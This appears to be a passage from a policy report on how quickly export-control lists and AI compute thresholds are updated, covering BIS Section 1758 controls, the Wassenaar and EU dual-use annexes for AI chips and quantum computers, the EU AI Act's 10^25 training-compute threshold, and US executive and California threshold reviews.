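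The same reasoning supported working with allies on peptide synthesizers, because British and Swedish companies also made them. The geospatial software control better illustrates the weakness of acting alone, since it was still unilateral when it lapsed.

The argument is weaker for AI chips. After October 2022, Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia's A800s and H800s, and later the much slower H20. They would have had less reason to buy them if foreign suppliers had offered equally good chips. BIS could therefore restrict these chips without first getting the Wassenaar governments to agree, at least for a time. Restrictions did risk harming American research and sales, but officials could have weighed that risk in 2020 as well as in 2022.

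A better defence of waiting in 2018 is that nobody knew then which features of an AI chip would matter most, so a threshold might have been wrong within two years. BIS could still have started measuring the chips and consulting manufacturers without imposing a control, and it would then have had less to do when the A100 appeared.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

BIS has planned new Section 1758 controls since late 2024. That December, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reported that BIS had added a planned proposal and request for comments to its agenda. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) gave December 2025 as the target date for a proposed rule.

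BIS missed that date. In June 2026 it sent the White House budget office a draft called "Critical Technologies Controls". *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) linked the draft to the same agenda item. The draft was now an interim final rule, so BIS apparently intended to put the controls into effect before considering comments on them. The public description said only that the rule would make changes "based on Section 1758 technology controls", so chip makers could not tell whether their products were affected. BIS does not appear to have published the rule since.

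Meanwhile, BIS completed little else of this kind. In January 2025 it added controls on two types of laboratory equipment, one that measures individual cells and one that identifies molecules, but it is unclear whether the agency counts these controls under Section 1758. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive over the next eighteen months and lists staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the reasons. In May 2026, a Federal Register notice (2026) invited participants in a meeting of BIS's emerging-technology committee to name uncontrolled technologies that the government should control, much as BIS had asked the public to do in 2018.

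An April 2026 copy of the U.S. Code shows that Congress has not amended *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* since 2018, so the agencies still have no deadline for identifying a technology. The most important recent change to the chip controls, the remote-access rule of November 2026, came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which is a core member of the steering committee.

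## The Wassenaar list and the EU dual-use annex

Section 1758 requires the United States to propose shared controls to other countries. For chips and computers, those proposals go to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps a common list of weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian products that also have military uses). Russia is a member, and the group has struggled to agree on new controls since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and the European Union now add computing items to their own lists without waiting for the group to agree.

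### From proposal to national law

The group revises its list once a year. A government proposes a change, and technical experts from the other states discuss it over the following months and may alter the threshold or wording. In December the governments adopt the changes that none of them opposes, so a single government can stop a proposal. The list has no legal force of its own, so each government has to write the changes into its national law.

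Wassenaar members took eight months to agree on the 2006 computer metric, and the United States took four more to put it into law. The United States took eight months to adopt the 2021 control on software for designing gate-all-around chips. The EU takes longer because it combines a year's changes into one act.

Entry 4A003.g, which covers equipment for combining the performance of several computers over fast external links, is a well-documented example of how a change reaches EU law. The Wassenaar governments moved two definitions into the entry in their list of 5 December 2024, which the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites among its sources. The European Commission consulted national experts on 12 June 2025 and adopted its act on 8 September. Although the change was only one of drafting, the new text took effect on 15 November, more than eleven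 months after the governments had agreed it. If the discussion before the vote adds eight months, a proposal takes about a year at best to become American law and about nineteen months to become EU law.

### Russia's veto

Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Commission was more cautious in the memorandum to its draft act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), writing that governments had made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

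The group has kept working, but mostly on older controls. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the latest changes agreed by consensus doubled the power at which many industrial lasers need a licence, raised the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, and removed controls on some analog-to-digital converters. The main new restrictions in that round, on DNA-making machines and a chemical-weapon ingredient, came from the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong. Governments can therefore still agree by consensus to raise outdated thresholds, but find it much harder to add new technologies.

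The Wassenaar list lacks a good measure of AI chips. Its main limit for computers still uses Adjusted Peak Performance, a 2006 metric that counts only 64-bit arithmetic. Governments have raised the limit from 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops, and a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips scores at most 47. The list also covers "neural network integrated circuits", with no threshold. However, the EU added a cross-reference from that entry to a new one for fast AI chips, which suggests officials did not want to rely on the old wording.

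### The American rule of September 2024

Several governments responded by adopting similar controls separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this approach part of US law with an interim final rule, published on 6 September 2024 with immediate effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The rule added 18 entries to the US control list, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* (2024). They cover quantum computers, some chip-making and 3D-printing equipment, and the know-how for making gate-all-around chips. BIS left AI chips in entry 3A090, a control that only the United States applies.

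BIS requires a licence to send the new items anywhere in the world, even to close allies. It waives the requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls, through a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). *Commerce Department Adopts Sweeping Changes in U.S. Export Controls* (Ward, Townsend and Lo, 2024) describes this as an entirely new type of exception. BIS decides eligibility item by item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not the chip-making tools qualifies only for the quantum computers. BIS lists the eligible countries in a separate chart, and the first were close allies in Western Europe, Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

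For countries not on the chart, licensing decisions depend on the destination. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* reports that BIS presumes approval for most Wassenaar members and presumes denial for countries such as China and Russia. It considers other applications case by case. An ally that has not matched the controls can therefore usually buy the product, but its suppliers have to apply for each licence, which gives the ally a fairly weak reason to adopt the controls.

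BIS also made concessions to industries that already worked across borders:

- Exporters of quantum items to most Wassenaar members had until 5 November 2024 to comply.
- Foreign employees who already had access to the newly controlled know-how could keep it without a licence, with some exceptions.
- Companies could continue sharing gate-all-around know-how with partners in certain friendly countries if the work had begun by 6 September 2024. JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor* notes that they have to report on it every year.

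No other government could veto the rule, but the participating countries have no equivalent of the December vote. If BIS changes a threshold, each country has to decide separately whether to follow, and BIS has to decide whether a country that doesn't follow still qualifies for the exception.

### How the EU added items without a Wassenaar decision

Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) lists the goods that companies need a licence to export from any of the 27 member states. National authorities grant the licences, but the Commission updates the list by delegated act, usually at least once a year. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two months.

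Article 17(1) of the regulation allows the Commission to add items only in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of the international non-proliferation regimes", which include the Wassenaar Arrangement. A Russian veto at Wassenaar had therefore kept items off the EU list as well. To get around this, the Commission proposed in a January 2024 White Paper that member states confirm among themselves that they accepted a control. The Commission would then treat that confirmation as a commitment under Article 17(1).

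On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". In its memorandum the Commission acknowledged that some of the items covered by these commitments were not yet on the Wassenaar list. Article 17(1) gives some support for relying on the commitments anyway, because it refers to what member states have accepted rather than what the whole group has adopted. An exporter could still argue that a state cannot accept a commitment as a member of a group that has not agreed to it.

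The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the whole annex on 15 November 2025, the day after its publication. The items that lacked Wassenaar agreement have entry numbers in the 500s, so exporters can see which controls apply only in the EU. The main computing items were:

- chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, and computers that contain them;
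- quantum computers, with their qubit chips and the devices that control and measure them;
- chips designed to operate at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder;
- know-how for making gate-all-around chips.

The EU calculates TPP the same way BIS does but set a higher threshold than the American 4,800. As a result, the 2025 list covered Nvidia's H100 but not the A100.

### The lag for quantum computers

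A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and its usefulness depends on how many it has and how reliably they work together. A threshold based only on the number of qubits would treat a large, unreliable machine as more capable than a smaller, accurate one. The EU entry therefore combines the number of qubits with the average error of the C-NOT gate, a basic operation on two neighbouring qubits. The American entry uses the same scale.

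| Working physical qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

A machine with 150 qubits needs a licence if its error is 0.05%, for example, but not if its error is 0.5%. Only "physical" qubits are counted, regardless of error correction, which combines many of them into one more reliable qubit.

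IBM presented its first commercial quantum computer, the Q System One, in January 2019. Measured from that date, the lag was 68 months for the American rule and 82 months for the EU list. But the Q System One had only 20 qubits, so it still would not need a licence. IBM's later 127-qubit machines were also outside the controls, because their typical error was several times the 0.1% limit. The governments had set thresholds above most of the machines on sale, so the lag may have been close to zero for the computers they meant to restrict.

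The steps in the scale could cause trouble later, because a manufacturer could easily design a machine to stay below a threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error of about 0.08% by the company's own figures. With fewer than 100 qubits, it would need an error of 0.01% or less to be controlled, but two more qubits of the same quality would put it over the threshold. There is no sign that Quantinuum chose 98 for this reason.

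The entry also excludes quantum annealers by name, so the exclusion is deliberate. These machines search for good solutions to optimisation problems but cannot run general quantum programs. The Canadian company D-Wave has sold them since 2011.

### The 2026 update

The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026. The Commission announced the resulting update on 14 September, and it took effect on 20 November, as AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) confirms. According to National Law Review, the list now also covers chips designed for data centres if they have a TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds match those in BIS's formula of October 2023.

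| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Controlled from November 2025 | Controlled from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Yes | Yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | No | No |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | About 5,280 | About 8.7 | No | No |

The EU's lag for the A100 was 78 months, compared with 29 for the United States. The EU avoided the problem that BIS had with the RTX 4090 by limiting the lower band to data-centre chips. But the EU entry, like BIS's formula, doesn't account for the speed of a chip's memory and links, so it doesn't cover the H20.

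The Commission also removed one control from its 2025 list. A general paragraph had covered know-how for developing, producing and using every computer in the category, which now included quantum computers. Another paragraph separately listed know-how for qubit devices and their control equipment, which would have been unnecessary if officials had meant the general paragraph to cover everything. The general paragraph's broad wording looks like a drafting mistake, and the EU took a year to correct it.

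### Speed and divergence

The new method has not made the EU much faster. Turning the member states' commitments into law took just under six months in 2025 and about seven in 2026, but the member states had needed sixteen months after the White Paper to make the first commitments. The whole process, from the White Paper to the 2025 list, took nearly 22 months, slightly longer than the usual route through the Wassenaar Arrangement. However, the new method has let the EU control items that Russia could otherwise have kept off the list indefinitely.

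The alternative was for each member state to act alone. By 2025 seven of them, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, had national lists covering some emerging technologies, and Hogan Lovells warns that these may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A company could in principle have moved a product to a member state without a control and exported it from there. The regulation partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, a member state to demand licences for items on another's list. The Commission publishes the national lists together for this purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). An entry in Annex I applies in all 27 member states, so the 500-series entries reduced the differences within the EU.

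Norway normally copies the EU list, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that it will adopt the 2026 changes too. The United States and the EU still set different thresholds for chips. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 1,000 square millimetres has a performance density of 5. BIS would require a licence to send it to China because its TPP is over 4,800, but the EU would not, because its TPP is below 6,000 and its performance density is below 5.92.

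Differences between the US and EU lists matter little for AI chips at present, because American companies design most of the fast ones and US rules still apply when a European firm re-exports them. Differences over quantum computers would matter more, because European companies such as IQM and Pasqal sell complete machines. If the EU had not matched the American entry, a buyer refused a licence in the United States could have turned to those companies.

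## Delegated acts and the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

The European Commission used delegated acts in 2025 and 2026 to put AI chips and quantum computers on the EU's export list. It can also change the AI Act's training-compute threshold by delegated act but has not done so. In late November 2026, the Commission's online text of Article 51 still listed the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations, the number negotiators agreed in 2023. France, Germany and several of the Commission's outside experts have asked for a change.

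### What crossing the threshold means

A general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for these capabilities before the model exists, so under Article 51(2) any model above the compute threshold is presumed to have them.

A model can have high-impact capabilities below the training-compute threshold or lack them above it. The threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The developer (the "provider", in the Act's terms) of a model above the threshold has to persuade the Commission that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. If the model is below the threshold, the Commission in practice has to show that it does belong there.

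Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The two weeks can therefore begin before training starts. In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues. They estimate that a developer can be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run, when it allocates the chips.

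The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some asked about model security and outside evaluations, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Experts first called the threshold in Article 51(2) outdated before it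 had these consequences.

### How the Commission could change the number

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts only if the law defines the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power to adopt them. The European Commission (2025) describes the training threshold as one of a few exceptions to the rule that only new legislation can amend the AI Act.

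The procedure starts when the Commission decides that a change is necessary. Under Article 51(3), it "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary", in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, but the article sets no deadline for an update and no interval for checking the threshold. By contrast, the Commission has to review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year. If there were a deadline, governments could sue the Commission for missing it. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission failed to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals by the date in the law. A government that sued over the training threshold would first have to prove that an update had become "necessary", which the Act does not define.

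The Commission next consults experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* quotes Recital 111, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs, which adds that the AI Office should involve scientists, industry and civil society. None of these people can veto the draft.

Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can block the act, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority, but neither can amend it. They have three months to object, or six if one of them asks for more time. The 2025 export list took just under three months from expert consultation to adoption. At that pace, a new training threshold would take about six months including the objection period, or nine with the extension. If the compute used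 to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, it would more than double in six months and more than triple in nine.

Ordinary legislation can be almost as fast. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, in November 2025, and it entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. Most EU laws take far longer, but Parliament and the Council were in an unusual hurry because they wanted to postpone duties that would otherwise have begun in August. Still, the comparison suggests that procedure alone does not explain why three years have passed without a new threshold.

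The Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act runs for five years from 1 August 2024, according to the text of Article 97 published by the Commission. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before it ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The delegation then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects by about the start of May 2029. Either can also revoke it at any time. Article 97 sets no other fixed occasion for the Commission to account for how it has used the power, and the Commission could make its report without changing the threshold.

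A delegated act could replace the 10^25 threshold with another number, and could "supplement benchmarks and indicators", for instance by adding a capability test. It could not redefine high-impact capabilities or remove the duties of providers above the threshold. It probably could not abolish the compute presumption either, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold and add other measures, but not remove the threshold. To stop measuring training compute, the Commission would most likely have to propose a new law.

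### Moving single models across the line

The Commission can also correct the threshold's mistakes one model at a time.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the provider bears the burden of proof. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is treated as having systemic risk from the day it met the conditions, so a cautious provider will comply while it waits for the decision.

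Article 52(2) lets the provider present its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training begins, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest comparing the planned model's design or functions with those of existing models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute, and the types of input and output the model handles. The compute criterion is looser than the one in Article 51(2), because officials can also infer compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training. The remaining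 criteria include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many business and individual users it has. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Designation does not depend on a floating-point count, so it is the Act's best way to handle hardware or training methods that the threshold measures badly. The Commission can also specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. But it must decide each designation individually, and officials have to know enough about the model to justify the decision. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

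Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet, so outsiders cannot tell how many providers have notified the Commission, or whether it has accepted any rebuttals or designated any models.

### Calls for an update, 2025 to 2026

Calls for a new threshold began before the duties applied. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to meet their obligations. The independent experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They thought that the 10^25 threshold might have been right when the Act passed, but that hundreds of models would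 exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to use the tools it had: a new threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, measures other than compute, and published enforcement priorities limited to frontier risks.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, published by the news service MLex on 30 July 2025, that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September about its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped chair the work on the Code, supported revising the threshold together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

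The Joint Research Centre study, published that October, recommended a threshold of 10^26. Six months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 97 to give the Commission more delegated powers but left the training-compute threshold unchanged. It justifies its amendments partly by delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists later dates for high-risk systems among the main changes, along with new prohibitions and stronger enforcement. The Commission began enforcing the original threshold six days after the Omnibus entered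 into force.

### How many models the threshold covers

The largest training run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold of 10^25 was about a fifth of the maximum when negotiators agreed on it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26.

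Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers would grow, starting with the total compute available for AI. They took two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from the historical record of training runs, and gave the lower one three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and running finished models.

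Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Developers have consistently used most of their training compute on models close to the largest size. In 2023, 90% went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra's size. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that more companies would train at the largest scale. They ran their forecasting model many times with varying assumptions and counted the AI models above each threshold.

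| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises faster each year, because the largest models exceed the threshold by a growing margin and more companies reach it. By contrast, the median forecast for models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 releases a year.

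These figures are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover. They include models that companies may never offer in the EU, such as some Chinese ones, and image generators that may not count as general-purpose. But the underlying database leaves out less notable models, and the forecast ignores companies that modify someone else's model. The growth rate is also partly a judgement, as Kumar and Manning say.

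The figure of 165 models also conflicts less with the chairs' figure of 5 to 15 than it seems to, because the chairs were counting providers. Fifteen providers with eleven models each would account for all 165. The burden on the AI Office depends on both the number of models and the number of providers. A provider can reuse much of its risk assessment from one model to the next, but a new provider has to build its safety procedures from scratch, and officials have to learn how it works.

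### The Joint Research Centre study's adjustment framework

Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Officials would decide how many models to cover, check that they had the staff to assess them, and set a threshold that would remain suitable until the next review. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so if reviews took place every six months, officials would need to allow for it roughly doubling between them.

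The study gives reasons to depart from that number. It says officials should raise the threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk in the models just above it. If smaller models acquire capabilities that once required huge training runs, officials should try other legal tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would also cover many old, weak models. The study also recommends publishing projected thresholds so that developers aren't surprised by a change during a training run, which typically takes two to six months.

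Suppose the largest training run today uses 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest runs grow fivefold a year, and officials want to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest. The threshold today would be 5 × 10^25. To allow for six months of growth, officials would roughly double it to 10^26. But a delegated act takes another six to nine months to come into force, so the threshold has to allow for 12 to 15 months of growth, which puts it between 2.5 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26. It would cover fewer models than officials intended when it first applied, and would match their intent only at the end of the six months.

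The study does not analyse this delay. Its summary suggests reviews twice a year, but at that frequency the Commission would begin each review before the result of the last one had taken full effect. The study's main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with industry consultation. This would help officials notice a problem earlier, but it would not shorten the objection period. The study also considers tying the threshold directly to the largest known training run.

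Erben and colleagues describe two developments that would undermine the framework. First, developers might improve existing models through additional training that barely changes total compute. The researchers had not yet seen signs of this, although they concede elsewhere in the study that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened. Second, algorithms might improve faster than compute grows. The researchers consider this the more pressing problem, partly because measuring algorithmic progress at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive.

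### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

A training-compute threshold has to rise as models advance if it is meant to identify the most advanced ones, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model with certain dangerous capabilities.

The difference grows quickly. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, near the low end of the estimates Barnett collected, a threshold that marks a fixed capability must fall by two-thirds each year. The table applies both rates to the original threshold.

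| Date | Following the frontier | Holding capability fixed | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| December 2026 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |

These annual rates are illustrations, not measurements. Lower rates would still move the two thresholds apart, but more slowly. If compute grew fourfold and efficiency doubled each year, the thresholds would differ by a factor of 512 after three years.

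Neither column's thresholds would be easy to adopt. A threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 might cover a handful of models or none. One of 3.7 × 10^23 is barely above the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and would cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. A threshold that fell to a third of its value each year would reach that level early in 2028, after which the Act would presume that practically every general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

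The Act's wording supports moving the threshold with the frontier. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. Article 51(3) refers to "the state of the art", which also changes over time. Under this definition, algorithmic improvements justify a lower threshold only when some developers become much more efficient than others. If every developer becomes three times as efficient, the models trained with the most compute are still the most advanced, so the comparison doesn't change.

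Hardware efficiency supports raising the threshold, though more slowly than the first column shows. Since 2018, faster hardware, longer training runs and larger numbers of chips have contributed about equally to the growth of training compute, according to a decomposition that Erben and colleagues reproduce. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each factor multiplies it by the cube root of five, or about 1.7, a year. Faster hardware alone would then justify a tenfold rise in the threshold only about every four years and four months. Recently, buying more chips has contributed the most. Article 51(3) doesn't include this in the two developments it names, but the words "such as" allow for others.

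### Raising, keeping or replacing the threshold

The case for raising the threshold is based on the Act's own definition and the AI Office's limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The Code's chairs wanted the safety unit to have 100. If these staff have to process notifications for models that are years behind the frontier, they have less time for the ones that might cause serious harm. A higher threshold would also reduce compliance costs for smaller companies, including European ones.

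If the threshold were raised tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, it would have covered only two models in April 2025, well short of the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models, which would again be too many.

A higher threshold would also miss more of the efficient models. Training DeepSeek's V3 on H800 chips took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate from model size and training data. That is about a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading models of late 2024. The Commission could designate such a model, but it would have to find it without a notification from the provider.

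One reason to keep the 10^25 threshold is that a filter can be too broad if companies can get out of it quickly. Erben and colleagues accept that the current number may be reasonable if the goal is to cover a wider range of models. A provider whose model is far behind the frontier can use the rebuttal procedure, which would in effect let the Commission update the threshold one case at a time. Companies also know the current number and have built their compliance around it. But this argument depends on a fast procedure, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal. It also describes successful rebuttals as exceptional. If most models above the threshold no longer belong there, most of their providers would need an exception, and the 36 staff would spend their time granting them.

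A higher threshold fits the Act better than the other option, as long as the Commission is willing to designate efficient models below it. Without those designations, the higher threshold would exempt the developers who get the most from their hardware.

Replacing the metric would address the underlying problem. Recital 111 (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. Training compute is becoming a weaker predictor of these as developers turn to inference scaling and train models on other models' output. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to explore capability-based thresholds, and the Joint Research Centre commissioned separate studies on identifying high-impact capabilities and on using a model's reach as a criterion.

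Officials cannot measure capability or reach until the model exists, and often not until people are using it. A benchmark can also lose its value within a year or two as models reach the top score, so the Commission would have to update it at least as often as a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues conclude that other metrics do worse than compute overall. A delegated act could use compute to trigger an early notification and a capability test after training to decide whether the full duties apply. The provider would then have a trained model to test when it made its case, and officials could set the compute threshold fairly low without imposing the full duties on every model above it.

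## Review duties in US executive and state AI rules

Executive Order 14110 gave the US Commerce Secretary the power to change a compute threshold, much like the European Commission's power, and a 2024 California bill would have given a state agency a similar power. Under the California law that followed, a state department only gives advice. All three set the initial threshold at 10^26 operations, and no official has yet changed a threshold through any of these reviews.

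### The interim limits of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on the AI models trained with the most compute, including the results of safety tests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how the order set the reporting threshold. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to define the "technical conditions" that made a model reportable, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary then had to update the conditions regularly, "as needed". Until the Secretary defined these conditions, the threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Computing clusters had a separate interim threshold of 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits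 per second.

The 90 days ended in January 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not publish a proposed rule until that September, more than seven months late. The proposal kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 and raised only the networking speed, to 300 gigabits per second. BIS had still not issued a final rule by January 2025, so the interim limits stayed in place until President Trump revoked the order that month.

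The delay probably did little harm in the case of the model threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, so a reviewer would have had little experience to learn from. The cluster limit needed attention sooner, because the order did not specify a bit length for the operations. A cluster needs about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but only 50,500 on 8-bit numbers. With the newer B200 chips, it needs about 22,000 on 8-bit numbers. BIS had already solved the bit-length problem for single chips by multiplying speed by bit length.

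The order also did not make clear whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialised data, counted towards the total. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 1.5 × 10^25 would have used 1.05 × 10^26 in total, but could argue that the model was still below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, roughly the point at which they found a statistically significant gain in performance.

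### California's bill and its successor

The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, had the strongest review requirement of these rules. Under the final text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to update the compute thresholds for training a model (10^26 operations) and for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered (3 × 10^25). A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the new numbers. One seat was for the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

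The agency still could not have changed some of the limits most exposed to hardware change. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), the bill covered a newly trained model only if the training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. That threshold would have risen with consumer prices, but the agency could not adjust it. Cheaper chips would therefore have taken models out of the bill's scope. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and sustains 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. If computation became 30% cheaper, the same run would cost $98 million and the bill would no longer cover the model. The agency also could not change the bill's definition of a computing cluster, which used the executive order's figures.

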